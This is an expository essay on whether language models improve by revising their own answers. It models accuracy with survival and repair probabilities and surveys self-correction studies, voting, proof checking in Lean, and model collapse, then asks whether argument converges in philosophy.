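Suppose that a correct answer survives a round of review with probability k, and that the review repairs a wrong answer with probability c. If a share a of the answers is correct before the round, the expected share afterwards is

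ka + c(1 − a).

Accuracy a stays the same from one round to the next when a = c/(1 − k + c). Each round multiplies the distance from that value by k − c, so if k is below 1 and c is between 0 and k, accuracy approaches that value from any starting point.

If k is 0.95 and c is 0.10, a review is twice as likely to repair a given wrong answer as to spoil a given right one. A model that starts with 80% of its answers correct still gets worse, because it has four times as many right answers as wrong ones. In the first round it spoils 4% of all its answers and repairs 2%, which leaves its accuracy at 78%. Over many rounds, its accuracy converges to 0.10/0.15, or about 67%. A model with the same two probabilities that started at 50% would improve towards the same limit.

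Only the overall accuracy converges. At 67%, each round changes about 3.3% of all answers from right to wrong and another 3.3% from wrong to right, and any single answer will almost certainly keep switching forever. The model therefore doesn't identify the correct answers in the limit. It would do so with probability one if k were exactly 1 and c were above zero, because every answer would eventually become correct and stay correct.

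In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this formula and compared it with the behaviour of real models. They used eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B, and eight sets of questions ranging from school arithmetic to programming, but did not test every model on every set. In each round, the model received the question and its latest answer, then answered again. Yang and colleagues estimated k and c from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions stayed close to the measured values. When they artificially set Llama3-8B's starting accuracy to values between 0% and 100%, its accuracy always converged to the same level. When they asked the model "Are you sure?", its accuracy on arithmetic fell towards a limit below its starting point.

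Five rounds are weak evidence for a limit, and other experiments suggest that k and c can change between rounds. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that one of DeepSeek's models repaired 20% of its errors in the first round and hardly any more after that. With a constant c of 0.2, it would have repaired about 49% in three rounds, provided that no repaired answer became wrong again. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, reached 68%. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's, and a slip is easier to repair than a mistake in setting up the problem. If models repair the easy errors first, a limit calculated from the first round will be too high. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) also found that when models wrote free-form answers, their early changes were often improvements, but later ones mostly replaced right answers with wrong ones.

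### Revision without outside feedback

The best-known early result was discouraging. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4's accuracy on 200 school arithmetic problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after it was asked to review its answers, and to 89.0% after a second round. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday matters fell much further, from 75.8% to 38.1% in one round, probably because the wrong options also looked relevant and a request to reconsider pushed the model towards them.

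Huang and colleagues explained the large gains that earlier researchers had reported. In some of those experiments, the researchers used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which amounts to setting k to 1. With this help, GPT-4's score rose to 97.5%. In another experiment, the model received some instructions only when it revised. Once Huang and colleagues put those instructions in the first prompt, the first attempts scored 81.8%, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

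Training can change the two probabilities. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, began with a Gemini model that solved 52.6% of a set of mathematics problems on its first attempt and 41.4% on its second. The model changed 15.8% of all its answers from right to wrong and 4.6% from wrong to right, so k was about 0.70 and c about 0.10. If these rates had stayed constant, further rounds would have lowered its accuracy to about 24%.

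Showing the model examples of good corrections helped little. In one version, it learned to leave every answer unchanged. Kumar and colleagues then rewarded it for correct answers at both attempts, with a bonus for improving between them. After this training, revision raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. The model now changed only 1.4% of all answers from right to wrong and 5.8% from wrong to right, so it had mainly learned to leave right answers alone. It received no feedback during the test, but it had learned to revise this way from rewards that an answer checker supplied during training.

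Newer results are mixed, and they depend heavily on the task. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 models whose weights are public. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no questions about a text, 10 of 28 on school arithmetic and 9 of 26 on inferring causes from correlations. Two of Zhang's cases show how much the starting point matters. The last row applies the formula to the measured rates:

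| | Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | Llama-3.1-70B, questions about a text |
|---|---|---|
| First answers correct | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Right answers spoiled | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Wrong answers repaired | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Correct after one revision | 43.0% | 88.2% |
| Limit at constant rates | 65% | 87% |

The larger model corrected the same share of its wrong answers as the smaller model and changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, yet its accuracy fell while the smaller model's rose by 25.5 points. The smaller model's starting score is surprisingly low for school arithmetic, so part of its gain may come from a poor first attempt, as in the case Huang and colleagues identified.

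One remedy is to revise only when the first answer looks doubtful. Revision lowered one model's score from 80.8% to 72.3%, but Zhang reports a score of 86.0% for that model when a program used features of the first answer to decide whether to revise. With the same approach, another model missed a gain of more than 27 points because the program never triggered a revision.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on six kinds of task and found that the benefit of revision depends on the task. One task was to make a logical formula true by choosing which of its variables are true. A solution can be very hard to find but is easy to check by working through the formula. On this task, revision raised Mistral Large's accuracy from 35% to 65% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 76% to 94%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of all its answers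 from right to wrong. On expert-level exam questions, one of Google's Gemini Pro models changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, for a net gain of about one percentage point.

Averaged over the models, revision helped on every task, so the title of the 2023 paper no longer holds as a general claim. Across the parts of one large test, the gain from revision correlated at 0.65 with how easily a model could check an answer. This figure is only suggestive, because two language models rated how easy the answers were to check. The formula task supports the link more directly, because working through a formula gives a model evidence beyond its impression of its own answer, even without outside feedback.

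### Many rounds and a vote

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) make the most optimistic use of the two-probability model in *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*. They observed that if c is larger than 1 − k for a question, the limit is above one half. A single run will still switch between right and wrong answers, but at any late stage most of a large number of runs will be right, so a majority vote can find the answer. If each of 100 independent runs is right with probability 0.6, the majority is right about 97% of the time.

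Liu and colleagues tried this on 60 problems from an American mathematics competition, using a small model and 64 parallel runs. The average accuracy of a run rose from 82.8% to 89.3% on the 2024 problems and from 74.4% to 83.4% on the 2025 problems. The model also solved five of the nine problems it had previously got wrong even when voting over 128 separate attempts, though one of the five took 80 rounds.

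This is real self-correction without outside feedback, but the guarantee depends on the question. If the probability of being right is 0.4 on a yes-or-no question, the vote will be wrong about 97% of the time, and more runs make an error more likely. The vote does better on questions with many possible answers, because the wrong answers usually differ and the right one can win with less than half the votes. The runs also share one model, so a misconception built into it will affect all of them. Someone who doesn't know the answers cannot tell which questions the vote gets wrong.

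In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) stopped a model derived from DeepSeek-R1 at different points in its reasoning and made it answer immediately. More reasoning did not steadily improve its chances of answering correctly. On harder questions, a vote among several shorter attempts often did better than longer reasoning that used the same amount of computation.

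### What an outside check adds

Suppose a model keeps proposing answers, each correct with probability c, until a check accepts one. If the check accepts every right answer and no wrong one, the model will almost certainly end with a right answer, after 1/c attempts on average. If it also accepts a wrong answer with probability f, the final answer is right with probability

c/(c + (1 − c)f).

With c at 0.1, this is about 92% when f is 1% and about 36% when f is 20%. A good check can therefore make a weak model reliable, but when a poor check accepts a wrong answer, the process stops and the error remains.

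Running a program on test cases is a check of this kind. One wrong output shows that the program is faulty, though a program with a rare fault may pass. A model's own approval is usually a worse check. Liu and colleagues also tried a procedure that accepted a solution once the model had approved it five times in a row and stopped without a solution after ten rejections in a row. It solved only two of the nine hard problems. Some runs stopped too early, and others accepted a wrong answer.

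A model can check its own answer well when the answer is easy to refute. In one of the competition problems, the task was to find the smallest possible sum of the distances from a point to the five corners of a pentagon. The model first gave a minimum of about 74.37. On review, it calculated a sum of about 70.07 for the point (10, 10). The correct sum is about 71.8, which is still below 74.37, so the point disproves the first answer despite the error.

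### A proof with errors in it

Mathematics has the strictest check, because people can write definitions and proofs in the programming language Lean so precisely that a computer can check every step. The validity of a formal proof is both verifiable and refutable, since a finite calculation settles it either way.

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math used Lean to check the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. About 100 mathematicians had proved it in roughly 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. They found many small errors in the published work, such as misprints and missing conditions, and departed from it in 34 places that were more noteworthy.

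The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the classification depends on. Axiom found counterexamples to an assertion that the theorem's 1986 proof relies on, as Cook explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026). The theorem is still true, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it by another route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

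The false assertion had been in the published proof for forty years, although a single counterexample was enough to refute it. Being refutable guarantees only that a persistent search will eventually find the error. Lean made the search systematic because it rejects any proof with a gap. Lean did not supply the argument needed to fill the gap, so Axiom still had to find it. Laudan's problem of replacement therefore remained, but a reliable check made it possible to recognize a successful replacement.

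Lean checks whether a conclusion follows from definitions, but people still have to make sure that the definitions mean what they intend. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it allows zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed but would not accept any proof of it. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the classification theorem means. According to the blog, the strongest evidence that these definitions are correct is that the proof exists, presumably because a mistaken definition could easily have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove.

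A valid formal proof also doesn't show that the original argument in ordinary language was valid. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI system translating a flawed argument into Lean may replace it with a different one that works, which proves the theorem but leaves the original argument unchecked. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This matters a good deal to anyone who hopes to check philosophical arguments by translating them, though little to someone who only wants the theorem.

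### Training on a model's own output

A model's output can also become training data for its successors. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that when each generation of a language model learned from the previous generation's text, quality declined and rare material disappeared first. They called this *model collapse*. The same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that it did not happen if each generation learned from the original data plus everything generated since.

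Peirce's urn, in which 60% of the balls are white, shows why the two results differ. A first model estimates the proportion from 100 real draws. It then uses its estimate to produce 100 imaginary draws, a second model learns from these alone, and so on. Each new estimate is on average equal to the last, so a mistaken estimate has no tendency to return to 60%. The estimates drift until some generation produces 100 balls of the same colour by chance, and every later generation then produces only that colour. The final colour is white with probability 0.6 and black with probability 0.4. If p is the current estimate, the average of p(1 − p), which measures how mixed the output is, shrinks by 1% per generation, so less than 1% of it is left after 500 generations.

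Now suppose that the draws accumulate. The batch from generation t makes up only 1/t of the data, so it adds at most 0.0024/t² to the variance of the estimate. The total variance can never exceed

0.0024 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 0.0039,

which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.063. The first model's typical error was 0.049. Keeping the old data therefore prevents collapse, but even a million imaginary draws will not bring the estimate closer to the truth, because they contain no information about the urn beyond the first 100 real ones. New real draws would. In mathematics, a proof checker can do a similar job, since a model that learns only from proofs that pass is learning something that its own output did not already guarantee.

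### Questions without an agreed check

Philosophers have no proof checker for most of their questions, and no observation settles whether, say, an action is wrong only if it does harm. They do have arguments, counterexamples, and the demand for consistency. One view is that these correct errors well enough for inquiry to make progress and perhaps reach the truth.

Many philosophers once defined knowledge as justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published counterexamples to this definition, and most philosophers gave it up. In a similar counterexample, a person glances at a stopped clock just when it shows the right time. She has a justified true belief about the time, but she doesn't seem to know it. Logic can also refute philosophical claims outright, as it refuted Popper's definition of closeness to the truth. Anyone who derives a contradiction from a theory has shown in finitely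 many steps that part of it is false.

The opposing view is that no convergence theorem applies unless a theory can be broken down into claims that evidence could refute. The characterization theorem of formal learning theory requires this. Consistency is too weak a substitute, because a utilitarian who accepts every unwelcome consequence of the theory can be consistent, and so can an opponent. Counterexamples like the stopped clock depend on the judgment that someone who reads the correct time from it lacks knowledge, and nobody can check that judgment the way an ornithologist checks a raven's colour. If the judgments are biased, further argument may only bring people closer to the bias.

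Agreement among people who correct one another may also be the only possible check. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, discuss Saul Kripke's puzzle about someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. Her past answers fit both addition and "quus", a rule that gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Kripke's answer was that one way of continuing is correct because it holds up when members of a community correct one another. Barman and colleagues note that a language model is tested only against a fixed record of such judgments. Kripke may be right about the meaning of "plus", which depends on how people use it. His answer is less plausible for questions that a whole community could get wrong, and if success simply means agreement, a guarantee of reaching it is worth little.

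The demand for refutable claims seems right if the goal is a guarantee. If two philosophical theories would face exactly the same arguments and judgments forever, no method is guaranteed to choose the true one. But a method without a guarantee may still do well, and the experiments with language models suggest ways to test whether it does.

Researchers could test models on questions whose answers can be checked, but hide the check from the models. For example, models could debate whether a mathematical conjecture is true, or who wrote an anonymous text, using argument alone. The researchers could then compare the results with a formal proof or an archival document that the models had never seen. If k and c were high enough for accuracy to approach 100%, even where no single step was easy to refute, that would be good evidence for trusting argument in philosophy too. If accuracy rose only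 where the models could check individual steps, as the results of Stav and colleagues tentatively suggest, that would be evidence against trusting it. The inference to philosophy would still assume that philosophical questions resemble the ones tested.

A second experiment would not require questions with known answers. Researchers could start models from opposite positions on a philosophical question, as Yang and colleagues started theirs from different levels of accuracy, and track how those positions change with revision. If the models kept disagreeing, or kept returning to positions they had abandoned, argument would not be correcting much. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because models trained on the same books may share the same mistakes. It would be stronger evidence of correction if the models had been trained on texts from different traditions and also reliably found errors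 that the researchers had planted in the arguments.
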